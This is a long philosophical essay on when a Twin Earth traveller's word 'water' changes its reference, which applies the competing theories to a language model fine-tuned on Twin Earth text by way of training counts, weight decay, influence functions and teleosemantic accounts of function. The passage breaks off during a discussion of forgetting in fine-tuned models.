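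Devitt also allows for a period before the change in which the reference is indeterminate. Suppose a word refers definitely to a liquid only if that liquid has at least two-thirds of the groundings, and that nothing is discounted. The same man's "water" would then be indeterminate from age 45 until age 90.

We also have to decide whose groundings to count. The calculation counted only the traveller's own. If we count those of everyone on Twin Earth who uses the word, his thirty years of drinking H2O contribute very little to the total, and his word should switch as soon as he joins their community. The date of the switch would then depend on what it takes to join a community, which we can't determine by counting groundings.

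Koch and Wiegmann tested whether ordinary English speakers accept that repeated contact can change a word's reference. In two online experiments, each with 200 participants, they described people stranded on Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says it contains water. Roughly 85 percent of participants judged her statement false. Some participants then read that the group had lived there for forty years, drinking the liquid and calling it "water". Others read that the group had fallen asleep on arrival and woken forty years later. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement.

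Among those who read about forty years of use, 32 percent changed their verdict from false to true, against 2 percent of those who read about forty years of sleep. In the second experiment, which used "salt", the figures were 47 and 9 percent. In a follow-up with "salt", Koch and Wiegmann asked the participants who still thought the statement false whether it would ever become true if people went on living there for much longer, and 28 percent of them said it would. Together with those who had already changed their verdict, roughly three in five accept that the word can change its reference without anyone intending it.

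These results count against a strict version of Kripke's theory, which allows no change in such a story. They don't support any particular date for the change, since participants disagreed about whether forty years was enough. The settlers had no local speakers to talk to, whereas Burge's traveller lives among people who have always used "water" for XYZ. The experiments therefore tested the effect of contact with the liquid but not the effect of deference to local speakers, and such deference might have made the change seem quicker.

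Michaelson wants to avoid voting altogether. He points out that some events have features that depend on what happens later. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing only because other singers later did the same. In Michaelson's simplified version of the Madagascar story, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias comes upon the island around 1500 and calls it "Madagascar", thinking he has found the place on his map. Whether this was a mistake or an unintentional baptism depends on whether others went on using the name for the island.

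Michaelson calls this view Futurism. In its simplest version, the traveller's word changes its reference when he first uses it of the new liquid, XYZ, provided that he goes on using it that way. If someone takes him home the next morning, that first use was just a mistake. Michaelson recognises that this conflicts with the usual judgement that a newcomer who calls XYZ "water" says something false. He therefore prefers a version in which the first use belongs to two practices at once, the old one and the one it begins. We can say what the word refers to relative to either practice, but often we can't say what it refers to without qualification until the old practice dies out or the speaker's attachment to it weakens. Michaelson does not claim to explain when that happens, so this version does not give a date for the change.

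### The samples he remembers

Jane Heal's account depends on what the traveller can remember, whereas Devitt's includes drinks that he may have forgotten. Heal starts from Putnam's idea that samples set the standard for a word like "water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* explains, she adds that people can use words in this way only because they remember particular specimens and can generally recognise them again. A slow switch would then be a change of standard, with specimens from the new environment replacing those from Earth after a while.

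During the first few days, the traveller's specimens would come from both planets. Asked what he means by "water", he might mention what he bathed in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter and what comes out of that tap. He bathed and skated on Earth, but the glass and the tap are on Twin Earth. He doesn't know the list is mixed, and nothing in it marks some specimens as the real standard. Heal asks, "Under what conditions, then, is a switch complete?"

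Heal (1998) thinks the change in reference will probably never be complete. The traveller may gather more and more specimens from Twin Earth, but the lake he swam in as a boy remains among his specimens. She concludes that his memories keep their content. He has confused two natural kinds, as someone might confuse two people who look alike.

If Heal is right, what the traveller says may never become plainly true, contrary to the usual story. The change would begin when the first specimen from Twin Earth joins the list, but there would be no date at which it is finished. It might be finished in someone who had forgotten every encounter with water on Earth, which is more likely for a traveller who moved at the age of two than for one who moved at thirty. It remains unclear why every remembered specimen should help to set the standard. Most people who learn that one bottle in their kitchen contains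 something other than water would drop the bottle from the list and keep the standard. After fifty years on Twin Earth, the traveller might do the same with a single childhood memory of water on Earth.

### Interpreting the traveller

In *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases* (2005), Sanford Goldberg proposes that we should by default interpret the traveller's words as meaning what they mean in his present surroundings. If the traveller orders a glass of "water" in a restaurant on Twin Earth, he is asking for twin water.

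According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several things can defeat this default. The traveller may have only just arrived. His reasons for a belief may make sense only if the belief is about the liquid on Earth. Or he may mean to report a particular event that took place on Earth, as when he uses "water" for the stuff he mixed with gin many years ago. Goldberg was unsure whether either of the last two would be enough by itself, but suggested that either would be enough if the traveller, on learning of the move, would also reject the Twin Earth reading of his words.

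Goldberg's rule sorts many utterances sensibly, and it allows a man to refer to twin water when he orders a drink and to water when he reminisces over it. But it makes an exception for a person who has just arrived, without specifying how long that exception lasts, so it leaves open the original question about timing, which is when the default begins.

Henry Jackman makes a related complaint in a note to *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge* (2015), where he observes that Goldberg describes which meanings words have where without explaining what gives them those meanings. In his own explanation, Jackman agrees with Evans that the dominant source fixes the reference, but argues that different sources can dominate on different occasions, because the point of a remark affects which of the speaker's beliefs carry the most weight.

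He takes an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. A student meets a man at a party and wrongly takes him for J. L. Aston-Martin, a famous philosopher whose papers he has read. When the student boasts to his seminar that he has met Aston-Martin, the name refers to the philosopher, since the remark would otherwise have no point. When he tells friends that somebody tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, it refers to the man at the party. Suppose the student and this man become close friends and remain so for many years, and the student never discovers his mistake. Most of his uses of the name will now refer to his friend, but a boast about knowing someone famous may still refer to the philosopher.

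On this view, there is no particular day on which the traveller's word changes its reference. Jackman imagines John, who is moved to Twin Earth at the age of twelve and spends forty years there. By 52 he usually refers to XYZ when he says "water", because most of the beliefs that matter to him come from his dealings with it. He still refers to H2O on occasions when his older beliefs matter more. These occasions become rarer as he ages, but Jackman agrees with Heal that the switch need never be complete. This presupposes that John can keep both meanings under one word, which is true on the addition view but not on the replacement view.

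Jackman can therefore say definitely what the word refers to in many single utterances, while describing a gradual trend for the word as a whole. To decide what it refers to in an utterance, Jackman asks which beliefs the traveller would keep if he noticed that they conflicted. Like Evans's test, this can leave cases undecided, when the traveller would have no strong preference.

### A slower planet

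Years are part of the environment, which an externalist who says that the change takes "some years" may not have noticed. In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) imagines Slow Earth, which is like Twin Earth, including its XYZ, except that almost everything takes a hundred times longer. If a slow switch takes one year on Twin Earth, does it take a hundred years on Slow Earth, a period its inhabitants would call one year?

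The traveller presumably has to slow down too, or he would see the rain creep towards the ground and know at once that something was wrong. He then drinks a hundred times less often by Earth's clocks. On a theory that counts groundings, such as Devitt's, the change takes the same number of drinks and therefore a hundred times as long. Evans's and Heal's theories have the same result, since the traveller gathers information and specimens at the slower rate. Most of Koch and Wiegmann's participants also seem to have cared more about use than elapsed time, since few of them thought that forty years of sleep had changed what the word referred to. If old groundings lose weight because the traveller forgets them, they also lose it more slowly.

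Mandik's main puzzle concerns words for time. If surroundings help to determine what "water" refers to, they should do the same for "hour". Oscar's "hour" refers to an hour on Earth, and his counterpart's refers to a period a hundred times as long. A traveller who moves to Slow Earth should therefore undergo a slow switch in "hour" too. Mandik argues that an externalist who accepts that this switch also slows down has a contradictory account of which facts determine the content of thoughts about time. The difficulty seems to be that actual duration must both matter, because it distinguishes the two kinds of hour, and not matter, because the switch keeps pace with local events however long they last.

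An externalist can perhaps avoid the contradiction by separating the question of what the word comes to refer to from the question of when it changes. The actual length of the periods that people on Slow Earth call "hours" would determine the new reference, and the number of those periods that the traveller has lived through and talked about would determine when his word acquires it. This reply is available only if the externalist's theory counts encounters of some kind. An externalist who says only that the switch takes a few years still has to specify whose years they are.

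## When does a model's word change its reference during fine-tuning?

As an illustration, suppose engineers pretrain a model on 10 trillion tokens of Earth text and then fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens of Twin Earth text, and "water" occurs once in every 10,000 tokens of both. At what point, if any, does the model's "water" stop referring to H2O and start referring to XYZ?

The engineers' training records let us turn the theories about the traveller into measurements, but the results differ widely. On one measure the word's reference never changes, and on another it changes at the very start of fine-tuning. The theorists did not have a switched model in mind, so applying their theories to one requires some choices that they didn't make.

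### Counting uses

At one use per 10,000 tokens, the Earth text contains a billion uses of "water" and the Twin Earth text contains 100,000. Twin Earth's share of the total is

100,000 / 1,000,100,000 ≈ 0.01%

If a word refers to whatever most of its uses trace back to, as it does on Devitt's theory if old groundings keep their full weight, the model's word does not change its reference. For a traveller who had spent thirty years on Earth, the same proportion would be about 26 hours on Twin Earth, and hardly anyone thinks his word would have changed its reference by then.

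The engineers would need another 10 trillion tokens from Twin Earth to reach a tie. They could instead train on the same billion tokens 10,000 times, but it is doubtful that repetition should count. A Twin Earthian who wrote that the water in the harbour was rough looked at the harbour once, however often the model processes her sentence. The same doubt applies to the pretraining text, where popular sentences appear on thousands of websites. Counting only the original encounters with the liquid would not measure anything about the model, because a library with the same books would get the same count.

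A count also ignores the order of the texts. If the engineers had trained on the Twin Earth text first and the Earth text afterwards, the totals would be the same, but the model would have moved from Twin Earth to Earth instead of the reverse. Evans denied that dominance is purely a matter of quantity, and a theory of slow switching has to take some account of which text came last.

### Overwriting the weights

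Training adjusts the same weights again and again, so later text may partly overwrite the effects of earlier text. The algorithm processes a batch of text and then adjusts the weights once, which is called an update. Imagine a toy model in which each update replaces 0.1% of whatever older text contributed. If we credit the weights at the end of pretraining entirely to Earth, then after *n* updates on Twin Earth text

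Earth's share = 0.999ⁿ

Half of Earth's contribution has gone after 693 updates, and nine tenths after about 2,302.

The number of updates in a billion tokens depends on the batch size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pythia models, a family that researchers use to study training, processed about 2.1 million tokens per update. At that batch size, the fine-tuning takes about 477 updates and leaves Earth with 62%. If the batches are a quarter as large, the same text takes about 1,907 updates and leaves Earth with 15%. It would be odd if batch size decided which liquid a word refers to, since engineers choose it partly to suit their hardware.

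The toy model is a simplified version of something real. Most developers train language models with an algorithm called AdamW. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that the weights it produces are a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count almost fully and very old ones count for almost nothing. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write the rule as

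θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Here gₜ is the adjustment that the algorithm computes from its recent batches, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The weight decay λ shrinks every weight, so each update keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the old weights. The toy model corresponds to ηλ = 0.001.

Developers typically set λ to 0.1, so the toy model would need a learning rate of 0.01, far higher than people normally use to fine-tune a large model. At a learning rate of 0.0001, replacing half of the old weights would take about 69,000 updates, and the 477 updates in our example would replace less than half a percent. That is nearly fifty times Twin Earth's share of the uses, but far from a majority. With no weight decay, the old weights do not shrink at all.

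These percentages do not divide the weights neatly into an Earth part and a Twin Earth part, because the effect of a Twin Earth sentence on the model depends on the ten trillion tokens of Earth text that came before it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the moving average leaves out how each update depends on the weights it starts from.

Experiments on real training runs only partly support the idea that recent text affects a model most. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training text, batch by batch in the original order. The models did about as well on the earliest batches as on text they had never seen. But they often did best on text from some way before the end, since developers lower the learning rate during training and very small updates have little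 effect. Nishida and colleagues measured how far each passage moved the weights towards their final values. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the average passage moved them furthest around update 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, 8 to 10 percent of passages moved them away from those values.

Text from early in training can also have lasting effects. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish finished with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. The experiment is not a close parallel, because German differs from English much more than Twin Earth text differs from Earth text. But it does show we can't assume that the text a model processed last has displaced what it processed first.

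### Taking sentences away

Most of a model's weights have no special connection with "water", so a share of all the weights is a crude measure of where the model's use of that word comes from. Researchers use more specific methods, called training-data attribution, to find the training text responsible for a particular output. These methods usually estimate how the output would change if a given piece of text had been left out of training. Researchers use them to trace errors and to work out which writers a developer might owe for the use of their writing.

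Answering this exactly would mean training a new model for every missing piece. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues first applied to large language models in 2023, estimate the answer from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training passage and z′ is the output we want to explain. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the loss on the passage responds to a small change in each weight, and so which way training on it would push the weights. ∇L(z′) is the gradient for the output. The matrix H describes how the loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse corrects for the fact that some changes in the weights matter much more than others. Roughly, a passage gets a high score if learning it would also help the model to produce the output.

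Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether these scores find the right text. They trained one model on the full text and another without any sentence that had a certain grammatical feature or stated a certain fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They compared the two to check that the first model had learned the feature or fact from those sentences, then looked at which sentences the influence functions scored highest. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

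Other recent work gives further reason for caution. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards and away from its own output, then see which training passages it predicts better or worse. They still describe finding the most influential text as an open problem. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence estimates match only weakly what happens when researchers change a language model's training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, so a philosopher could choose one that supports a preferred date for the switch.

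Better estimates wouldn't solve a problem specific to the switched model. Attribution methods score strings without using any information about which planet they came from. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that influence functions use only the final weights, so they give identical passages the same score regardless of when the model processed them. A Twin Earth sentence would therefore get the same score as an identical sentence in the Earth text. If every Twin Earth sentence had duplicates in the Earth text in the same proportion as the uses of "water", adding up the equal scores would bring us back to 0.01%.

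Wang and colleagues therefore ask more exactly what would have happened if the model had not seen a passage at a given point in training, and training had then continued as before. In a Pythia model that they trained on a small part of its usual text, the influence of passages was high very briefly at the start of training, low for a long time, and then rose again towards the end. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) likewise reports that leaving out the same example at different stages had different effects.

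Wang and colleagues also found that later passages reduce the influence of earlier ones that resemble them. If a model sees one passage about quantum computing early in training and many more later, the first matters less because the model could have learned the same things from the later ones. Each Twin Earth sentence about rain or soup should therefore reduce the influence of earlier Earth sentences on the same subject, which looks like a slow switch in progress.

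But the Earth text had the same effect in advance. After a billion uses of "water", the model has little left to learn about how people use the word, so leaving out any one Twin Earth sentence would hardly matter. Without any of them, we would have θ₀, the pretrained model, which already uses "water" well. Leaving out the Earth text would produce a much worse model, although 100,000 examples might be enough to teach it the more common uses of the word. Removing text and the toy model of overwriting are both reasonable ways to measure causal influence, but if we have to credit the model's use of "water" to one planet, removing text favours Earth, whereas the toy model could favour Twin Earth.

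### What the word is for

A word's reference may depend more on what the model's internal states for it are supposed to do than on how much text shaped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which a representation's content depends partly on functions, usually understood as what something was selected for. Hearts also make noise, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Something can have a function and fail to perform it, which leaves room for mistakes. A theory of content must allow for mistakes because, as Papineau notes in *Teleosemantics*, any representation portrays the world as being a certain way, and the world may not be that way.

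In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this approach to language models. They argue, there and in the version published in 2026, that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. A model trained on text can have this information indirectly, through the people who wrote the text.

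Selection is harder to find in pretraining, where the model succeeds if it predicts the next token, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasise fine-tuning on human feedback. Raters rank the model's answers, partly for truth, and training favours the kinds of answers they prefer. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive because they carry information about the world. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as when a model trained on the moves of a board game develops states that track the positions of the pieces.

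In our worked example, the fine-tuning consists only of predicting text. If reference requires feedback, neither body of text gives the model's "water" states the function of carrying information about a liquid, so they have no reference to change. Suppose we add raters. On Earth, they mark down the claim that water puts out burning oil, because of how H2O behaves. Raters on Twin Earth later mark down the same sentence because of how XYZ behaves. The rankings are the same, but different facts make them correct. A modest amount of feedback from Twin Earth might then change what "water" refers to, even though 100,000 uses of the word in text could not.

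Suppose that only Twin Earth supplies raters. The "water" states would get their first worldly function there, although almost all their information came from people writing about H2O. Coelho Mollo and Millière require both information and selection, but they give no rule for when the two involve different liquids. It seems wrong to ignore the Earth text completely, but also to call the model's answers false because they don't fit Earth, when nobody trained it to be right about Earth.

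*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* questions whether language models have the right history of selection, and argues that feedback directs their states towards what people believe rather than towards the world. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that water conducts heat better than copper will reward the wrong answer. Even if this argument is right, a switch could still happen. If externalism is true of the raters, those on Earth have beliefs about water and those on Twin Earth have beliefs about twin water. The model's states would then still be connected with different liquids, though less directly.

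The date of a switch also depends on which part of the model's history determines a function. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske argued that an inner state gets its content from what it carries information about while someone is learning the concept. A child learning "robin" may call a sparrow a robin, and her parents correct her until she uses the word only for robins. If something else later triggers the same inner state, she is mistaken.

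Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends and mere use begins. Engineers can seemingly supply that point for a language model by naming the update after which its weights stopped changing, but the switched model has two such updates, one at the end of pretraining and one at the end of fine-tuning. If the learning period ended with pretraining, "water" refers to H2O no matter how much the model is fine-tuned. If the period includes fine-tuning, the model learned the word from accounts of both liquids, and the word presumably refers to either. For "water" to refer to XYZ alone, fine-tuning would have to count as a second learning period that cancels the first, and it is unclear why it should when the model keeps almost everything it learned.

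Peter Godfrey-Smith's account of function has nearly the opposite result. In "A Modern History Theory of Functions" (1994), he argued that a trait's function depends on why selection has kept it in the recent past, which may differ from why it first spread. An organ that helped distant ancestors digest bark no longer has that function if it has long survived for some other reason. On this account, the original Earth text matters much less for the switched model, because its "water" states persist during fine-tuning by helping to predict what people on Twin Earth wrote about XYZ.

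How soon the function changes depends on how much training counts as recent. If only the last 100 million tokens count, Twin Earth text makes up half of the relevant history after 50 million tokens of fine-tuning, when fine-tuning is 5% complete and the model has processed 5,000 new uses of "water". If the last trillion tokens count, Twin Earth text never makes up more than 0.1% of the relevant history. Biologists can often leave "recent" vague because selection has favored the same effect for many generations. Applying Godfrey-Smith's account to a model that has just switched to Twin Earth text requires a more exact definition, which the account doesn't give.

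### Whose usage the model follows

Putnam's "elm" referred to elms because he deferred to other speakers, regardless of how many elms he had seen. Likewise, a traveller to Twin Earth can come to defer to the people around him long before most of his experience of the liquid is of XYZ. If deference is what matters, we need to know when Twin Earthians become the speakers whose usage determines what the model's words refer to. This might happen when the model trains on their text, when a company deploys it among them, or when one of them talks to it.

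The training signal gives a good reason to date the switch to the first update, but that seems too early. During fine-tuning, the algorithm compares each prediction only with what someone on Twin Earth wrote. The Earth text still influences the weights, but it no longer determines whether a prediction is correct. However, a traveller doesn't usually change what he means by a word the first time a local corrects him. A token can also be correct for reasons other than what the word refers to. One could train a model in the same way on transcripts of a parrot, whose words don't refer to anything.

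Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend a related idea before raising a difficulty for it. Perhaps a model is a cultural technology like a printing press, and even its new sentences inherit their meaning from the human text behind them. A letter about water is still about water if someone photocopies it on Twin Earth, so on this view the place where a model runs would make no difference. But a photocopy has one original. A sentence from the switched model has sources on both planets, and we are left to weigh them by counting, by tracing influence or in some other way. (The difficulty Lederman and Mahowald raise concerns names that a model invents for new things, which have no human original, and "water" is not one of those.)

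If the company's plans affect what a word refers to, as on Wheeler's view, the switch could happen at deployment. But it would not be a slow switch, and it might happen years after fine-tuning or before fine-tuning had finished.

By Rhee's standard, which looks at how a speaker uses words and takes corrections, the switched model defers to whoever is talking to it. If a chemist on either Earth or Twin Earth tells it that the liquid in a certain lake isn't really water, it will probably accept the correction. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows for something similar, since they suggest that examples in a user's message can give a model a function that lasts only while it is working on that message.

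A traveller can be on only one planet at a time, but a company can run copies of the same model on Earth and Twin Earth at once. If use determines what a word refers to, "water" may refer to twin water in one conversation and to water in another at the same moment. Its reference then depends on the conversation, so it is hard to say that the word has switched in the model.

### Text that teaches nothing new

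In the silent case, the model has almost nothing to learn about "water" from fine-tuning. Twin Earthians use the word just as people on Earth do, so the pretrained model already predicts their sentences about as well as it predicts new sentences from Earth. At the lowest point of the average loss, the weight updates from different passages cancel out. Real training stops before that point, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, so further text may still improve the model a little, but the control model would improve in the same way on Earth text. It is therefore unclear how the Twin Earth text could give the word a new reference if it leaves the model's use of the word as it was.

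One might argue that something is a source of a word's content only if it makes a difference. The sentence that teaches a child the word "otter" makes a difference, but the ten thousandth sentence about otters that she hears as an adult doesn't. By this standard, Earth remains the only source of content for the model's word "water", however long the fine-tuning lasts. Even 10 trillion tokens of Twin Earth text, enough to match the number of tokens from Earth, would not change what the word refers to.

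This argument would also rule out slow switches in people. The traveller already knows how to use "water" when he arrives on Twin Earth. He learns where the local taps are and which river floods, but his general use of the word stays the same, which is why he notices no change. An externalist who accepts that his word changes its reference must therefore accept that experience can change reference without teaching a new use.

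What starts a disposition can differ from what sustains it. Someone may first believe that a shop closes at six because a friend told her, and keep believing it because she sees the posted hours every day. Even if the friend was guessing, the posted hours give her good reason to believe it. Perhaps Twin Earth text similarly supports the model's use of "water", while the Earth text only explains how that use began.

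With weight decay, fine-tuning can literally replace what pretraining contributed to a weight, even if the weight's value stays the same. Take a weight of 2, and suppose as before that each update shrinks it by 0.1%, or 0.002. If Twin Earth text pushes it back up by 0.002 each time, it stays at 2. After 693 updates, only about 1 of that is left over from pretraining, and the Twin Earth text has supplied the rest. Someone who compared the weight before and after would conclude that fine-tuning had done nothing, but without those pushes the weight would have fallen by half.

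This reply depends on the training settings. A model's stored weights don't fade with disuse, as a person's habits may, so if the engineers turn off weight decay, the Twin Earth text has no steady decay to offset. The text could still help sustain the model's use of "water" if training on other subjects would otherwise have disturbed it, as experiments on forgetting suggest it might.

Engineers could test this by adapting Sindlinger and colleagues' method. They would remove every sentence containing "water" from the Twin Earth text, fine-tune a second copy of θ₀ on the rest, and compare how well the two copies predict the word. If the second copy did worse, the removed sentences had been sustaining the word's use. If it did equally well, those sentences had not been needed, although the remaining sentences about rain, ice and swimming might have had the same effect. Sindlinger and colleagues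 cite studies in which models learned a grammatical construction from related constructions after researchers had removed every direct example.

A positive result would show that Twin Earth text helps maintain the model's use of the word, but not that whatever maintains a use also fixes its reference. Dretske's learning period rules out that further claim by definition, since a concept that someone has finished learning keeps its content whatever sustains it later. Godfrey-Smith's account fits the claim best, because it defines a thing's function as what explains why that thing has lasted. An externalist who wants the silent case to be a real switch therefore has good reason to prefer an account based on recent history, but will have to specify how recent that history must be.

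Some of the Twin Earth text does more than sustain the model's use of "water". If the text reports a flood that happened after pretraining ended, the model can have learned about that flood only from people who saw XYZ running through their streets. It would be strange to say that the model is writing about H2O when it describes the flood, even if its general use of "water" still comes from Earth. The case as stated contains many more new sentences of this kind, but they mostly change what the model says about the liquid's composition.

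### Deployment without training, and training without deployment

If sustaining a word's use can change its reference, perhaps the reference of a model's word can change without fine-tuning. Suppose a company copies θ₀ to Twin Earth and runs it there for ten years without changing its weights. Millions of people ask it about gardens and plumbing, and all of them use "water" to refer to XYZ. The counts of training text, the moving average and the attribution scores stay the same throughout.

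A human parallel would be a traveller on Twin Earth who talks to the locals every day but forgets each day overnight. His contact with the liquid leaves nothing that could outweigh his years on Earth, so it is hard to see how his word could undergo a slow switch, unless talking to the locals is enough on its own. Giving the model contact with the liquid would not help much either. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a language model gains new powers of reference merely by being attached to a robot body. A watering robot on Twin Earth that took its instructions from θ₀ would pour XYZ on the tomatoes, but nobody would have trained the model on the results.

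Selection could still occur without fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a state as selected if the information it carries has helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". Suppose that customers on Twin Earth try several models and keep the one whose plumbing advice works best with XYZ. The company makes more copies of that model and deletes the others. The model's weights don't change, but it now survives partly because its "water" states fit XYZ. On a recent-history account, this might give those states a new function. This selection would be weak, since customers choose whole models, and many may have chosen this one for reasons unrelated to water.

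Suppose the switched model is used only on Earth, where it advises a gardener to give his tomato plant a few litres of water twice a week. If the Twin Earth fine-tuning has changed what "water" refers to, the advice is about twin water, which the gardener will never encounter. He takes it to be about water and follows it, and the plant does well. In the silent case, no number of such exchanges would reveal a misunderstanding, because everything the model says about twin water is also true of water, judging by either planet's text.

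Most people would probably say that the model told the gardener how much water to use. Goldberg's default rule, which interprets words by the speaker's present surroundings, gives the same result if we count the gardener's surroundings as the model's. But the rule makes an exception for a traveller who has just arrived, and a model with fixed weights is always in that position. Without the exception, θ₀ would refer to twin water in its first conversation on Twin Earth, and the switched model would refer to water as soon as someone on Earth asked it a question. An externalist can accept this, but then the switch is not slow, and the Twin Earth text does not cause it.

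## Does the old meaning survive the switch?

Even if fine-tuning on Twin Earth text gives the model's "water" a new reference, the word may also keep its old one. Philosophers disagree about this in the traveller's case. On the *replacement view*, his concept of twin water replaces his concept of water. On the *addition view*, he ends up with both concepts and uses one word for them, without realising there are two.

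### One concept or two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls replacement the default interpretation and lists Peter Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner among the philosophers who adopt it. Ludlow argues from externalism that if a person's surroundings determine what he thinks about, then the traveller has lost the connections that let him think about H2O, because he now lives among people who talk only about XYZ.

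Burge never accepted this. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, quotes a 1998 note in which Burge wrote that "cohabitation was always the assumed case" and that he had not discussed replacement because he thought it clearly implausible. Gibbons had already defended addition independently. He found it easy to see how contact with a new liquid could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. If a man who has moved to Twin Earth remembers his first swim in the sea and says the water was really salty, he seems to be talking about the H2O he swam in.

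Ludlow objected that the addition view makes good reasoning bad. Boghossian gives a simple example in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*. The traveller reasons that anyone who floats on water gets wet, that Pavarotti once floated on water, and that Pavarotti therefore once got wet. If his general belief is about twin water and his memory of Pavarotti is about water, the conclusion doesn't follow, and he can't discover the mistake by reflecting on his thoughts. Burge replied that memory keeps the content fixed when people reason in this way. Kraay accepts that some arguments seem valid when they aren't.

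Boghossian accepts the addition view but raises another difficulty for it. Anyone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond, however silly the question. The traveller cannot deliberately ask whether water is twin water, because he thinks he has only one concept. Boghossian leaves open whether this means the traveller doesn't really have both concepts.

It can also be hard to tell which concept the traveller is using. Heal considered a traveller who says that water is the only thing he now drinks, but that many years ago he drank water fortified by gin. We might argue that the first "water" refers to what he drinks now, that the second means the same as the first, and that both are therefore about twin water. But we could equally start with the second "water", take it to refer to what he drank with gin years ago, and conclude that both are about water.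 On the addition view, each occurrence can have its own content, but then the traveller changes the subject halfway through his sentence.

The traveller might instead have a single concept that covers both liquids, much as "jade" covers two different minerals. According to Kraay, Sven Bernecker considered this possibility for the period just after a switch. Or it might be indeterminate which liquid the traveller's word refers to.

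Kraay prefers addition, mainly because replacement would prevent the traveller from remembering his earlier thoughts. But he admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Burge and Ludlow both rely on untested claims about how human memory works.

### A word that partly refers to two liquids

Even if it is indeterminate what "water" refers to, some of what the traveller says about water may still be true or false, as Hartry Field showed in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Newton had a single quantity, but Einstein's theory distinguishes rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Thomas Kuhn had argued that the laws physicists recover from Einstein's theory for slow-moving bodies are not really Newton's laws, and *Meaning spaces* quotes his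 passage on this as a statement of the view that reference is unstable. Field proposed instead that Newton's word partly referred to each quantity.

Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* (2020), explain Field's rule with a simpler case adapted from Joseph Camp. Fred buys an ant colony, and the shopkeeper tells him that it contains only one big ant. Fred names the big ant Charley, but the colony has two big ants. To evaluate a sentence about Charley, we read the name as referring first to one big ant and then to the other. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false. "Charley is an ant" is therefore true. "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false if only one of the two is eating.

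We can apply the same rule to a switched speaker's "water", reading it first as H2O and then as XYZ. "Water is wet" is true on both readings, so it is true. "Water is H2O" is true on one and false on the other, so it is neither. The other views give different results, if we take "water is H2O" to mean that all water is H2O:

| Sentence | Replacement | One content covering both | Partial reference | Addition |
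|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is wet | true | true | true | true |
| Water is H2O | false | false | neither | true of water, false of twin water |
| Water is XYZ | true | false | neither | false of water, true of twin water |
| Water is H2O or XYZ | true | true | true | true |

The views agree on most of what people ordinarily say about water but disagree about its composition, which the texts never mention in the silent case.

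Field's rule has trouble with statements of identity. As Frost-Arnold and Beebe point out, "Charley is Ant A" and "Charley is Ant B" are both neither true nor false, yet together they imply that Ant A is Ant B, which is false. Similarly, "water is H2O" and "water is XYZ" together imply that H2O is XYZ. Field's rule does make the conjunction "water is H2O and water is XYZ" false, since no single reading makes both halves true, but it doesn't identify which half is wrong. Frost-Arnold proposes a more complicated rule, under which "Charley is Ant A" is false.

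Stricter theories make every simple sentence about Charley false, or deny that any of them has a truth value. Frost-Arnold and Beebe surveyed ordinary speakers, whose judgements fitted theories on which a confused name can still refer to one or more things. On a stricter theory, a switched model whose "water" was confused in this way could no longer say anything true with a sentence as simple as "water is wet".

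### What fine-tuning erases

Researchers can examine how further training changes a model in more detail than they can examine the traveller's memory. Several experiments show that much of what a model learned earlier survives later training, even when the model stops producing it. If later training had erased it, that would have favoured the view that the new meaning replaces the old one.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on 100,000 of these people and then taught it to answer questions about them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10 percent.

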